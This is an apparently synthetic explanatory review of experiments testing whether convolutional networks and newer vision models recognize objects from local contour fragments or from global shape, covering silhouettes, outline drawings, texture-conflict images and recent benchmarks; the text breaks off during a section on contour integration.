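# Evidence that convolutional networks classify from local contour fragments rather than global object shape

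## Local contours, global shape and how experiments separate them

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from many labelled photographs to assign labels such as "camel" or "teapot" to new ones. Since 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat older methods at recognizing objects, psychologists and computer scientists have asked how closely such networks resemble human vision, including in how they use shape. A person can name a camel from its black silhouette, seemingly from the way its humps, neck and legs fit together. A network could reach the same label more simply, by detecting certain short pieces of edge wherever they appear in the picture. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, argued that networks work this way and named the claim the local contour feature hypothesis. Other groups have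 since extended the hypothesis, tested it on newer networks and found exceptions.

### From pixels to a label

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small squares of weights, perhaps three pixels by three. The network multiplies each filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position in the image. This produces a map with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern, for instance a dark-to-light edge at a certain slant. The second layer applies its own filters to those maps, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner. Later layers combine these patterns in turn.

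Pooling between some of the layers replaces each small neighbourhood of a map with a single value, often the largest. This shrinks the map and discards a little information about exactly where a pattern lay. A unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, grows from layer to layer. The last layer produces one score per category, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.

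Most of the networks in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Researchers often report top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five most probable labels. Baker and colleagues noted that by 2018 the best network had a top-five error rate of less than 3%, against about 5.1% for people. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label, and the network can learn to use any cue that helps, including fur, colour, background, a corner or a whole outline.

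The layered design of convolutional networks suggests that early layers detect edges, middle layers assemble wheels and windows, and the last layers combine these into a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this the shape hypothesis and cite several prominent researchers who held it. The design doesn't guarantee that networks work this way, because a unit with a large receptive field can either respond to how parts are arranged or add up evidence from all over the picture regardless of where each piece is.

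### Short pieces of edge and the arrangement of parts

A contour is an edge line in an image. The bounding contour separates an object from its background, while other contours, such as a zebra's stripes, lie inside the object. A local contour feature is a property of a short stretch of contour, such as a corner, a curve or a straight run. Global shape, or configuration, is the spatial arrangement of an object's parts relative to one another and to the whole. The review *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023) uses the example of a cat, where the outline of an ear is a local cue and the position of the ears on top of the head is part of the global shape. Baker and colleagues give the ratio of an animal's neck length to its body length as another global property.

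The difference between local contours and global shape is one of degree. Even the claw of a hammer is a small arrangement of edges, though Baker and colleagues think a network could capture it by encoding a few neighbouring orientations. In *Forest Before Trees*, the psychologist David Navon (1977) proposed a relative definition, in which a scene is a hierarchy of parts within parts and one feature is more global than another if it is above it in the hierarchy. Researchers who test networks mostly draw the line at parts that have names, so the curve of a handle is local and the place where the handle joins the cup is global.

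Ordinary photographs can't show whether a network uses local contours or global shape, because they nearly always contain both. A camel's humps, feet and neck, for example, nearly always appear in a camel's arrangement. A classifier that checks only for these parts will therefore give the same answer on almost every test photograph as one that checks how they fit together, so high accuracy is no evidence for either. Experimenters have to make pictures that contain an object's local contours or its global shape, but not both.

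### An invented camel

Suppose a crude classifier scores a silhouette by its contour fragments, giving three points for each hump curve, two for a neck curve and one for each leg end. It labels the silhouette "camel" at ten points or more. A two-humped camel scores 6 + 2 + 4 = 12. A second classifier instead gives four points for each of three spatial relations: the humps stand side by side above the trunk, the legs hang below it, and the neck rises from one end. The same camel also scores 12 on this classifier.

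The silhouette can be cut apart and reassembled with the legs on top, the humps underneath and the neck in the middle. Alternatively, a fresh copy can be given a fine saw-tooth along its whole edge, with every part left in place.

| Image | Fragments present | Score by count | Relations that hold | Score by position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact silhouette | 2 humps, 1 neck, 4 leg ends | 12 | 3 of 3 | 12 |
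| Parts scrambled | 2 humps, 1 neck, 4 leg ends | 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Edge roughened | none in smooth form | 0 | 3 of 3 | 12 |

A network that uses only local contour features should still name the scrambled camel but fail on the roughened one. A network that uses global shape should do the opposite. Baker and colleagues found the first pattern in VGG-19, a 19-layer network, and the second in people.

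Real images separate local contours from global shape less cleanly than the table does. Cutting and rejoining a silhouette makes new corners at the seams and removes a few old ones. With the roughened figure, the position classifier scores its 12 points only if it can still detect the hump under the saw-teeth as a bulge of about the right size. A network that used the arrangement of parts but located them by their smooth curves would fail on the roughened camel too. Success on scrambled figures is therefore stronger evidence that a network relies on local contours than failure on roughened ones.

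Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and averages the scores without regard to position. With patches 33 pixels across, it reached 87.6% top-five accuracy. They point out that for such a model, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a complete one. BagNet shows that a classifier can get most ImageNet labels right without using the arrangement of the patches, but it doesn't show whether a network without this restriction works the same way.

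### Why people should be sensitive to the whole

The expectation that people will follow arrangement comes from about a century of work on perception. The Gestalt psychologists held that the visual system groups elements of a scene into wholes according to regularities such as similarity, closure and good continuation. Their law of Prägnanz states that perceptual organization will be as "good" as conditions allow, though Van Geert and Wagemans (2023), in *Prägnanz in visual perception*, stress that the law has little content until someone defines "good". Later experiments gave parts of the Gestalt account firmer support. *A sub-Riemannian model of the visual cortex with frequency and phase* summarizes work by Field and colleagues showing that people perceive separate fragments as one unit far more readily when the fragments line up along a smooth path than when their orientations change rapidly.

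Navon's 1977 experiments bear more directly on parts and arrangement. Navon showed people large letters made out of small letters. The large letter exists only as an arrangement of the small ones, and *Letters in the forest* observes that an experimenter can vary the two levels of such figures independently. In one experiment, 14 students identified either the large letter or the small ones. They took 462 to 477 milliseconds to identify the large letter, whatever the small ones were. They took 573 milliseconds to identify the small letters when the large figure was neutral and 664 when it was a conflicting letter. The large letter therefore interfered with identifying the small ones, with no measurable interference in the other direction.

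*The forest revisited* (1981) reports that the size of the effect, and even its presence, depends on how large the figure appears and where it falls on the retina. *Global interference during early visual processing* lists other conditions that can shrink or reverse the effect, including widely spaced small letters and the length of exposure.

Biederman and Ju (1988) found that people name simple line drawings about as fast as colour photographs. Twenty-five of their 29 objects were man-made, with well-specified geometrical forms, according to *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision* (1993), so the result may hold less well for fruit or animals. It also shows only that people can do without surface detail, because a line drawing keeps both the local contour features and their arrangement. Biederman (1987) had proposed that both matter. On this theory, the visual system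 divides an object at its sharp concavities, matches each piece to a simple solid such as a cylinder or a wedge by edge properties like straightness or curvature, and identifies the object from the combination.

### Whether a network uses shape, could use it, or holds it unused

Baker and colleagues distinguish three questions about whether networks process shape. The first is whether a network trained in the ordinary way uses shape when it assigns a label. The second is whether some other training could make a network use shape. The third, a matter for formal analysis, is which shape features a network's computations can extract at all. Their experiments address only the first question. They suspected that even training designed for the purpose would not produce a network that classifies by global shape alone, but they left that question to future experiments.

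When a network labels a camel silhouette filled with zebra stripes "zebra", its internal values may still carry information about the camel's shape that the stripes outweighed. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem. A network's use of another cue doesn't show that shape information is missing or unusable. They therefore removed the competing cues, using plain silhouettes and outlines, and checked whether the network then gave the correct label.

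*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* identifies two gaps in this evidence. The first is domain shift. The test images differ in kind from the training images, and this alone can lower accuracy. A network might use both local and global shape on photographs, but only its use of local shape might carry over to black figures on white. The second gap is that these experiments record only the final label. Earlier layers could extract shape information that the last layers discard because texture or colour predicts the label better. To find it, researchers have to compare the network's internal activity for different images, or train a second classifier on that activity.

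### Texture bias

The best-known experiment on shape in networks set it against texture. Texture bias is a tendency to label an image by its surface pattern when surface and shape point to different classes. Geirhos and colleagues had found networks much worse than people at recognizing silhouettes and edge drawings, but domain shift could have explained some of the gap. To get images closer to photographs, they used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another. One image showed a cat with elephant skin.

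They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, 80 for each of 16 everyday categories, and showed them to four networks trained on ImageNet and to people, who saw each image for 300 milliseconds. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

We can't tell from these figures whether the networks used local contours or global shape. Geirhos and colleagues define an object's shape as the whole set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, which includes both the point of a cat's ear and the position of the ears on the head. A network that only counted ear tips would therefore have its answer counted as "shape". Texture answers are also ambiguous, because the texture images for man-made objects often showed many copies of the object,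 such as rows of bottles, and the neck of a bottle is a local contour feature. The answers of a network that relied on short pieces of contour could thus be counted as either shape or texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the method. The first is this leakage of local shape into the texture cue. The second is that style transfer also painted the texture across the background, which gave the texture far more area than the object. The third is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) had already tested the effect of the background texture by fading it out and comparing how similarly networks represented images that shared a shape or a texture. A ResNet-50 trained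 on labels stayed biased towards texture until the background texture was entirely gone, and then showed a slight bias towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training weakens this dependence considerably.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the score is also only a ratio. Suppose a network gives 20 shape answers and 80 texture answers, for a score of 20%. If a change in training impairs its response to texture, leaving 20 texture answers and the same 20 shape answers, the score rises to 50% although the network recognizes shape no better.

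Researchers still use the cue-conflict test but interpret it more carefully. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a shift towards shape on images with conflicting cues but does not describe it as reduced reliance on texture, since a preference under conflict doesn't establish what a network depends on. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) proposes a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, and a measure of sensitivity to each cue. A network can prefer shape, or be sensitive to it, without using the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues found that three training methods known to raise the shape score did little or nothing to help networks tell apart objects built from identical pieces.

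## Recognition of silhouettes and of objects with the wrong surface

A silhouette has no texture, inner detail or natural colour, so a network that names one correctly must be using the object's outline. It may be using only individual corners and curves, however, because a silhouette preserves these as well as their arrangement. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested networks on silhouettes in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* and concluded that networks learn to represent shape much as people do. In 2018, Baker and colleagues got similar scores on silhouettes but concluded that networks use only pieces of the contour.

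### Silhouettes as evidence of human-like shape sensitivity

Kubilius and colleagues started from a standard set of 260 drawings of common objects and kept the 61 whose names exactly matched an ImageNet category. They showed CaffeNet (a close relative of AlexNet), VGG-19 and GoogLeNet each drawing in colour, in greyscale and as a black silhouette. Each network made one guess per picture from the 61 names. Thirty people, ten for each version, saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, then typed a name from a list of 657.

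The networks correctly named 80 to 90% of the coloured drawings. Their accuracy fell by about 15% in greyscale and by a further 30% on silhouettes, to roughly 40%. Guessing would give less than 2%. People also did considerably worse on silhouettes, but still scored about 20% higher than the networks. All three networks tended to fail on the silhouettes that people found hard.

Some of these silhouettes were hard to recognize for reasons unrelated to how networks work. Filling in a drawing also fills its holes, so a doughnut becomes a disc. In *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of silhouette and outline versions*, Wagemans, De Winter and colleagues (2008) made silhouettes from line drawings in the same way and found that correct identification ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the object.

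The claim of human-like sensitivity rests partly on other experiments in the same paper. One used nine invented shapes that combined three styles (spiky, smooth and cube-like) with three overall proportions (tall, square and wide). People judge such shapes to be alike when they share a style, and the networks' last layers grouped them in the same way. However, these styles consist largely of local contour features, such as sharp points or right angles. Overall proportion, a global property, had less influence on the grouping. A network that used only local contour features could have produced this result, so it isn't evidence against Baker and colleagues' view.

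### Objects with another object's surface

Baker and colleagues first had VGG-19 label 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. Twenty showed animals and 20 showed man-made objects, including a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. Unlike in the cue-conflict images, the texture stopped at the object's edge.

The network's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images, the texture for 4, and neither for the remaining 31. The shape's label was among its top five choices for 8 images and the texture's label for 7. For an airplane with an otter's fur, its top three choices were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", in that order. Most of the images were evidently too unlike the network's training images for either cue to work, so the experiment is a poor measure of which cue the network prefers.

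VGG-19 recognized the shapes of artifacts more often than those of animals. The shape's label was in its top five for 7 of the 20 artifacts and 1 of the 20 animals, and the average probability of that label was 17.9% for artifacts and 1.75% for animals. Its results for the texture labels were about the same in both groups. When Baker and colleagues compared just the two labels for each image, the shape label had the higher probability for 14 artifacts and 3 animals. They report that people named the shapes readily in pilot studies, but give no figures.

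They considered several explanations for this difference. A sofa can have any fabric while a leopard's coat hardly varies, so training may lead a network to give texture less weight for artifacts. An animal's outline may be a poor cue to learn because it changes with posture. Or the network may use only local contour features, which separate a hammer from a trombone better than four-legged animals from one another.

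### Glass figurines

The same group also showed AlexNet and VGG-19 photographs of 20 glass figurines, half animals and half artifacts. People can recognize a glass elephant even if they have never seen one before. Neither network's first choice was correct for any figurine. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for a shark and a grand piano, while AlexNet had it for none of the figurines. VGG-19 labelled a goose "web site", a polar bear "can opener" and a fox "chain". Goblets, vases and water jugs were common wrong answers from both networks, so they were probably using the glass as a cue.

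Baker and colleagues saw little sign that the networks had any access to the figurines' shape. They noted that for 15 of the 20 figurines, VGG-19 gave the correct label a probability below 0.1%, the value for an even split among 1,000 categories. This is weak evidence, because when one label receives half of the probability, most of the other 999 must fall below 0.1% whatever the network has detected. For the piano, for example, VGG-19 put 53% on "radio telescope". The correct label ranked about 163rd on average, whereas a random ordering would put it near 500th.

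The network may have detected only that a figurine looked more like an animal than a tool. To test this, Baker and colleagues compared the probability the network assigned to the correct label with the average for the other nine labels of the same kind. The correct label fell below that average for seven of the ten animals and five of the ten artifacts. The comparison is demanding because one large probability can pull the average above most of the labels, but the results give no sign that the network could tell one glass animal from another.

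### Black, white and red silhouettes

The networks did best on plain silhouettes. Baker and colleagues filled the 40 silhouettes from the texture experiment with black. VGG-19 ranked the correct label in its top five for 20 of them, and first for 12. AlexNet ranked it in its top five for 15. These results are broadly in line with the 40% that Kubilius and colleagues found, although they counted only the top choice among 61 names instead of the top five among 1,000.

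The number of correct answers fell from 20 to 7 when Baker and colleagues changed the figures to white on a black background, and to 9 when they used red figures on white. VGG-19 recognized the black cannon but had "fire engine" among its answers for the red one. The contours were identical in all three versions, so a lack of shape information can't explain the drop. Baker and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contain more black objects than white or red ones, including objects photographed against a bright light.

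VGG-19 recognized at least 13 objects in black that it missed in white, so it could get enough information from their contours to identify them and still mislabel them when the colour was unfamiliar. Some of its failures on the glass figurines may also have come from the unfamiliar surface rather than from an inability to use contours.

Baker and colleagues compared the networks' score of 50% with nearly perfect recognition by people. They didn't report a measured human score for these 40 silhouettes, but people named about 97% of the intact silhouettes in one of their later experiments. People did far worse on the silhouettes used by Kubilius and colleagues, so the gap between people and networks depends a good deal on which silhouettes the experimenter picks.

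### The errors that suggested the local contour feature hypothesis

VGG-19 classified half of the black silhouettes correctly, so it was using some information about their form. Baker and colleagues examined its errors to find out what that information was. One silhouette showed a black bear, with the main points of its outline joined mostly by straight lines. The psychologist Fred Attneave had shown decades earlier that people can recognize a cat drawn this way. VGG-19 gave "black bear" a probability of 0.03%, and its top five labels included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch".

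A real bear has no straight edges, while a warplane has many straight edges and a few short curves. Baker and colleagues therefore suspected that networks rely on local contours where people rely on global shape, which led to the local contour feature hypothesis.

Other errors also seemed consistent with classification from local contours. VGG-19 labelled an electric guitar "shovel", "hatchet" or "assault rifle". Its first choice for a porcupine was "bald eagle", perhaps because the spines resembled feathers. For the glass shark, it ranked "warplane", "hammerhead" and "airliner" above "great white shark". A shark's fins and tail look rather like an airplane's wings and tail.

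The hypothesis could also explain the advantage of artifacts, which made up 13 of the 20 black silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly. The claw of a hammer or the curve of a French horn is strong evidence of what the object is. Animals more often have similar curves and differ in their proportions, although some have distinctive parts, such as a ram's horn or a flamingo's legs.

### How well the errors support it

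A network that used global shape imprecisely could also make several of these errors. A shark and an airliner both have a long, tapering body with flat projections at the sides and an upright fin at the tail. A hammerhead is another shark. A guitar and a shovel both have a long shaft with a broad end. The eagle label for the porcupine and AlexNet's confident "goose" label for a lion are harder to explain by global shape, but the goose label has no obvious local explanation either.

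The artist changed the bear's edge but kept the arrangement of its parts, which would make it better evidence if Baker and colleagues had also reported a test of the same bear with its natural curves. VGG-19 failed on 13 of the 20 animal silhouettes, so it might have failed on the curved bear too. Kubilius and colleagues had also found that networks didn't treat straight and curved versions of simple solids as very distinct, which counts somewhat against the idea that straight edges made the network classify the bear as a warplane.

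The grand piano fits the hypothesis least well. VGG-19 gave the glass piano's correct label a probability of 20.6%, and it still did well after the experimenters blurred or covered the keys. Baker and colleagues suspected that it was using the regular curve of the top board, but VGG-19 failed on all five of the other glass pianos they tried, although the curve was visible in two. All six pianos had very similar global shapes, so global shape can't explain the one success. Baker and colleagues concluded that some other local shape feature was probably responsible, though a reflection in the glass could equally explain it.

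The artifact advantage is also weaker evidence than it seems. The texture experiment and the plain silhouette experiment used the same 40 shapes, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. If animals and artifacts were equally easy, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would occur by chance about one time in nine. The changing posture of animals would also explain the advantage just as well.

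Interpreting errors after the fact generally gives weak evidence, because the interpreter can choose which errors to discuss and which resemblances to point out. VGG-19 produced 200 top-five answers for the black silhouettes alone, and Baker and colleagues discuss only some of them. Others, such as "mortarboard" and "academic gown", probably reflect the black fill. They also did not define a measure of local similarity in advance. Their description of the warplane's contour, "straight edges and a few shorter rounded edges", would fit hundreds of ImageNet categories.

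Kubilius and colleagues had read the same kind of mistake as a sign that networks decide mainly by shape. One of their examples was a bee labelled "grasshopper", but they had no explanation for a lion labelled "whistle". To settle the matter, an experimenter has to predict which images the network will get right. Baker and colleagues did this in their next experiment, in which they scrambled the parts of silhouettes and roughened their edges.

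### Silhouette scores in 2025 and 2026

AlexNet and VGG-19 are both more than ten years old, and many newer models do much better on silhouettes. The usual test is now the set of 160 black silhouettes, ten for each of 16 categories, on which Geirhos and colleagues found that their four networks did much worse than people. Their participants saw each silhouette briefly, then saw a noise pattern and had 1.5 seconds to choose a category. *RecConv* (2024) reports 57 to 61% accuracy on this test for five small, newer networks.

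Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, half of the set, in *More Accurate, Less Human*. The models included vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. People had scored 71.9%, and 34 of the models did better. The table lists a selection of the models. Its last column shows how much a model and people fail on the same silhouettes, where 0 means no more overlap than their accuracy alone would produce.

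| Model | Type | Correct | Agreement with people's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | | 71.9% | 0.49 (between pairs of people) |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional network | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional network | 80.0% | 0.37 |
| SigLIP | image network trained with captions | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | vision-language model | 83.5% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | vision-language model | 82.3% | 0.44 |
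| Claude Opus 4.6 | vision-language model | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | vision-language model | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | vision-language model | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | vision-language model | 85.1% | 0.49 |

With only 80 images, each score is uncertain by about eight or nine points either way, so ResNet-50's lead over people is weak evidence that it recognizes silhouettes better. Athreya and Malladi left out six silhouettes for which GPT-5.4-Pro gave no usable answer. Counting them as errors would lower its score to about 79%. Of the 34 models that beat people on accuracy, only four matched the agreement between pairs of people: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5.

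ResNet-50 was also one of the four networks that did badly in the original study, where it had to use its own ImageNet labels. Athreya and Malladi instead took the network's internal values for the other 80 silhouettes, formed a typical pattern for each category, and assigned each test silhouette to the nearest pattern. The higher score suggests that ResNet-50 had extracted enough from the contours to tell most of the categories apart, and that much of the earlier failure came from turning this information into a label for an unfamiliar kind of picture. The vision-language models chose from a list of 16 names without this help.

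Athreya and Malladi's claim that recognition of these silhouettes must rest on global shape doesn't follow, because the silhouettes keep all the local contour features. When a network has only 16 categories to choose from, the curve of a wheel may be enough to identify a bicycle, and a sharp point may be enough to identify a knife.

The human score of 71.9% also comes from people who saw each image only briefly, a limit the models did not have. In *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), ten people scored 100% on clean black-and-white silhouettes, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.7%, GPT-4o scored 77.4% and the openly available models scored between 12% and 60%. These silhouettes included words and numbers as well as animals. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that vision-language models did much better on shapes of recognizable objects than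 on abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect on both.

In a harder test, *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) showed 26 vision-language models photographs and silhouettes of the same objects. On 100 ImageNet categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.6% on photographs but 17.1% on silhouettes. The same model scored 83.5% on the 16-category test.

Much of the difference probably comes from the categories. The 100 include green mambas, diamondbacks and several breeds of dog, which few people could distinguish by outline alone, and the scoring accepted only the exact name. On a set with 20 broad categories, the average accuracy of the openly available models fell less steeply, from 64% to 45%. For thin objects such as combs and mops, which have little surface, it fell only from 47.5% to 46.5%.

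Baranwal and colleagues report human performance only for their Pokémon silhouettes. Dedicated fans name about 70% of the first generation, and GPT-4.1 named 58%. The silhouettes in all of these tests were white on black and at most 200 pixels across. The same colouring cut VGG-19's score from 20 to 7, so without a black-on-white version for comparison, we can't tell how much of the models' drop is due to the missing surface and how much to the colouring.

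## Recognition of outline drawings, whole and broken

An outline drawing shows an object's bounding contour as a thin line, with the same colour on both sides. Filling it in gives a silhouette with the same contour, and *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* points out that line drawings contain at least as much information about shape as silhouettes do. In the 2018 experiments, VGG-19 recognized half of the black silhouettes but almost none of the outlines. If it had recognized the silhouettes from their contour, whether from short pieces or from the way they fit together, it should have recognized about as many outlines.

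### The 2018 experiment

Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on 40 outlines from the internet, half animals and half artifacts, each drawn as a thin black line on plain white. Neither network's first choice was correct for any of them. VGG-19's top five labels included an acceptable one for two outlines, a beer bottle ("wine bottle") and a coffee mug ("cup"). AlexNet's top five included an acceptable label for one outline. People named the outlines easily, even when the experimenters mixed them with photographs.

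The correct label ranked 328th on average, compared with about 500th by chance. Its probability was higher than the average of the other 19 labels in its category for 12 of the 20 animals and 10 of the 20 artifacts. Baker and colleagues treat this as chance. But the comparison is as demanding as it was for the glass figurines, so 22 out of 40 may reflect a little information about shape, though far too little to name the objects.

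The original outlines and silhouettes showed different objects, so the outlined objects might have been harder to recognize. To check, Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on outlines of the same 40 silhouettes. Its top five labels included the correct one for 3 of these outlines, compared with 20 of the black silhouettes.

The wrong answers were repetitive. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's top five for 19 of the original 40 outlines, and "corkscrew" for 15.

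### Why a missing fill might matter

One possible cause is that the networks don't assign figure and ground, which means working out which side of an edge belongs to the object. People see a closed outline as the edge of whatever it encloses, so they see the white area inside as an object but not the white area outside. *Border ownership-dependent tilt aftereffect* describes cells in the macaque visual cortex that respond more strongly to an edge when the object lies on one particular side of it, even if the object extends far beyond the cell's receptive field. Baker and colleagues see no obvious equivalent in a convolutional network. If this is right, a network should do well when a fill marks the object's side of the contour and badly when nothing marks it, which fits the results.

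But convolutional networks can learn to assign borders to shapes. Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, trained AlexNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 to report which of two overlapping rectangles owned the border between them. Networks trained on filled rectangles also did well on outlined ones, while networks trained on outlines stayed around chance on filled ones. This is only loosely relevant to the 2018 failure, because the networks depended heavily on the junctions where one rectangle's edge disappears behind the other, and the outline of a single camel has no such junctions.

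Another possibility is that the networks treated the line itself as a thin object. This would explain the wrong answers "hook", "safety pin" and "syringe", and probably "corkscrew". If so, bulky objects should get very low probabilities, yet the two outlines that VGG-19 got right were a bottle and a mug. Baker and colleagues also mention a trombone and a tandem bicycle, whose labels got more than 0.1%, but these are weaker evidence against the explanation because both objects have thin parts.

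The "envelope" answers suggest a third cause. A white picture with thin black lines looks like a photograph of an envelope with writing on it. If this resemblance caused the answers, the same outlines in other colours should produce far fewer "envelope" answers, though not necessarily more correct ones. Baker and colleagues didn't report this test. They considered whether the networks failed because outlines are flat, but rejected the idea because silhouettes are just as flat and the networks did nearly as badly on the glass figurines, which aren't flat.

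Finally, the failure could be plain domain shift. The early layers might extract what is needed from a line drawing while the last layers, which were trained on photographs, fail to connect it to a label. In that case, retraining only the last layers should restore much of the accuracy. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) provide a small piece of evidence for this in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*. They retrained only AlexNet's final layer to tell outlines of circles from outlines of squares, and its error rate was 1.7%, so the layers trained on photographs evidently extracted usable information from the outlines.

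Filling in an outline can help people too when the image is poor enough. *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025) tested people on images made of spots of light, like those a visual prosthesis might produce, and found that they identified filled objects more easily than sparse outlines.

### Photographs, drawings and sketches inside one network

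Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) tested the domain-shift explanation most directly, in *From photos to sketches*. They had an artist draw each of 42 objects twice, once as a line drawing with contours close to those in a photograph, and once as a looser sketch with less detail, bent contours and some features drawn at the wrong size. They showed the drawings, the sketches and the photographs, which were cut out from their backgrounds, to VGG-16, and asked people online to name the objects in one word.

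| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet images repainted with other textures | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16, last layers retrained on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

To see where the ordinary network went wrong, Singer and colleagues measured how differently each layer responded to every pair of objects, and compared the results for photographs, drawings and sketches. If a layer handles drawings like photographs, two objects that produce similar responses as photographs should also produce similar responses as drawings. The match between photographs and drawings improved up to the fourth of the five pooling layers and then fell steeply. The match between photographs and sketches was weaker and fell to about zero by the last layer before the output. A copy of VGG-16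 with random weights showed a similar rise but no fall, so the fall must come from training on photographs.

The late layers kept enough information about the drawings for a simple classifier to tell man-made from natural objects better than chance. But when Singer and colleagues trained that classifier on the layers' activity for photographs, it didn't work on drawings. Like the photo-trained classifier, the network's own output layer learned only from photographs.

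They then froze everything up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained the rest on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 51,000 drawings, roughly 50 for each ImageNet category. Accuracy on drawings rose from 14% to 79%. The frozen layers had therefore already been extracting enough information from line drawings to classify most of them, so neither the lack of figure-ground assignment nor the thinness of the lines can have been an absolute obstacle. Training on repainted images, without any drawings, also improved accuracy, which suggests that reliance on texture was part of the problem.

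Domain shift is therefore probably the main reason VGG-16 failed on these drawings and a large part of the reason VGG-19 failed in 2018, though Singer and colleagues' drawings were more detailed than bare outlines. We can't tell from their result what the retrained layers use, and the network could still be recognizing the drawings by their corners and curves.

The sketches are more interesting here because they distort local contours but still let people see how the parts fit together. Retraining barely helped the network recognize them. Singer and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have had little practice with loose sketches, since ImageNet-Sketch consists mostly of detailed drawings, or recognizing a loose sketch may require processing of global shape that such networks lack. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. People don't seem to need extra time to process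 abstract drawings. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* reports that information about an object's category appears in the brain about as quickly for drawings as for colour photographs.

### A dog made of rectangles

People can see a dog in a few plain rectangles set at the right angles, although no single rectangle looks like part of a dog. Baker and colleagues gave AlexNet such a picture in their 2020 paper. ImageNet has 120 dog categories, and the most probable of them ranked 33rd in AlexNet's output. If the labels were ordered at random, the first dog category would rank about eighth on average.

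AlexNet clearly didn't detect a dog, but the reason is less certain. It failed on nearly all ordinary outlines as well, and there is no comparison with a normal line drawing of the same dog. The result also comes from only one picture.

Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, tested the same ability more thoroughly and on newer networks. They used 24 items, such as a giraffe, a key and a runner, each shown as a photograph, a realistic line drawing and a cartoon made only of segments, triangles, squares and ellipses. Instead of asking for labels, they took a picture in one format and ranked all 24 pictures in another by how closely the network's internal activity for each matched its activity for the first picture. The correct match should come first, and guessing would put it between twelfth and thirteenth on average.

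The best network, with an average rank of 2.2, was a version of DINOv3, which learned from a very large set of images without labels. Pajot and colleagues set the human rank at 1, reasoning that people recognize all the pictures immediately, and conclude that the networks still fall short. Networks trained to classify labelled images did worst, although they had also generally learned from fewer images.

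An average of 2.2 contrasts sharply with AlexNet's failure on the dog. A fish drawn as an ellipse and a triangle retains little of a real fish's contour, so a network that matches it to a photograph must be using something coarser than corners and curves. This could be the arrangement of the parts or simply the object's overall proportions, which might be enough to pick out a key from only 24 items. The average also includes the easier matches between photographs and realistic drawings.

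### Contours broken into dots and dashes

People can recognize an outline even when most of it is missing. They join the remaining pieces into a continuous contour, a process called contour integration. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) measured how well people and 1,038 models do this.

The pictures were made from photographs of 48 everyday objects, four in each of 12 categories such as boots, lamps and bananas. A filter found the contours in each photograph and their direction at every point. A program then placed small elements along the contours. In one version the elements were short dashes that followed the contour's direction, and in the other they were round dots, which have no direction. The fullest pictures had as many elements as would fit without overlapping. The others had fewer, in eight steps down to 12% of that number.

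Of the 50 participants, half saw dashes and half saw dots. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose one of the 12 categories. The pictures became fuller during the session, so people might have learned the objects as they went. Such learning is unlikely, because ten more people who saw only the fullest broken pictures, the whole contours and the photographs did equally well.

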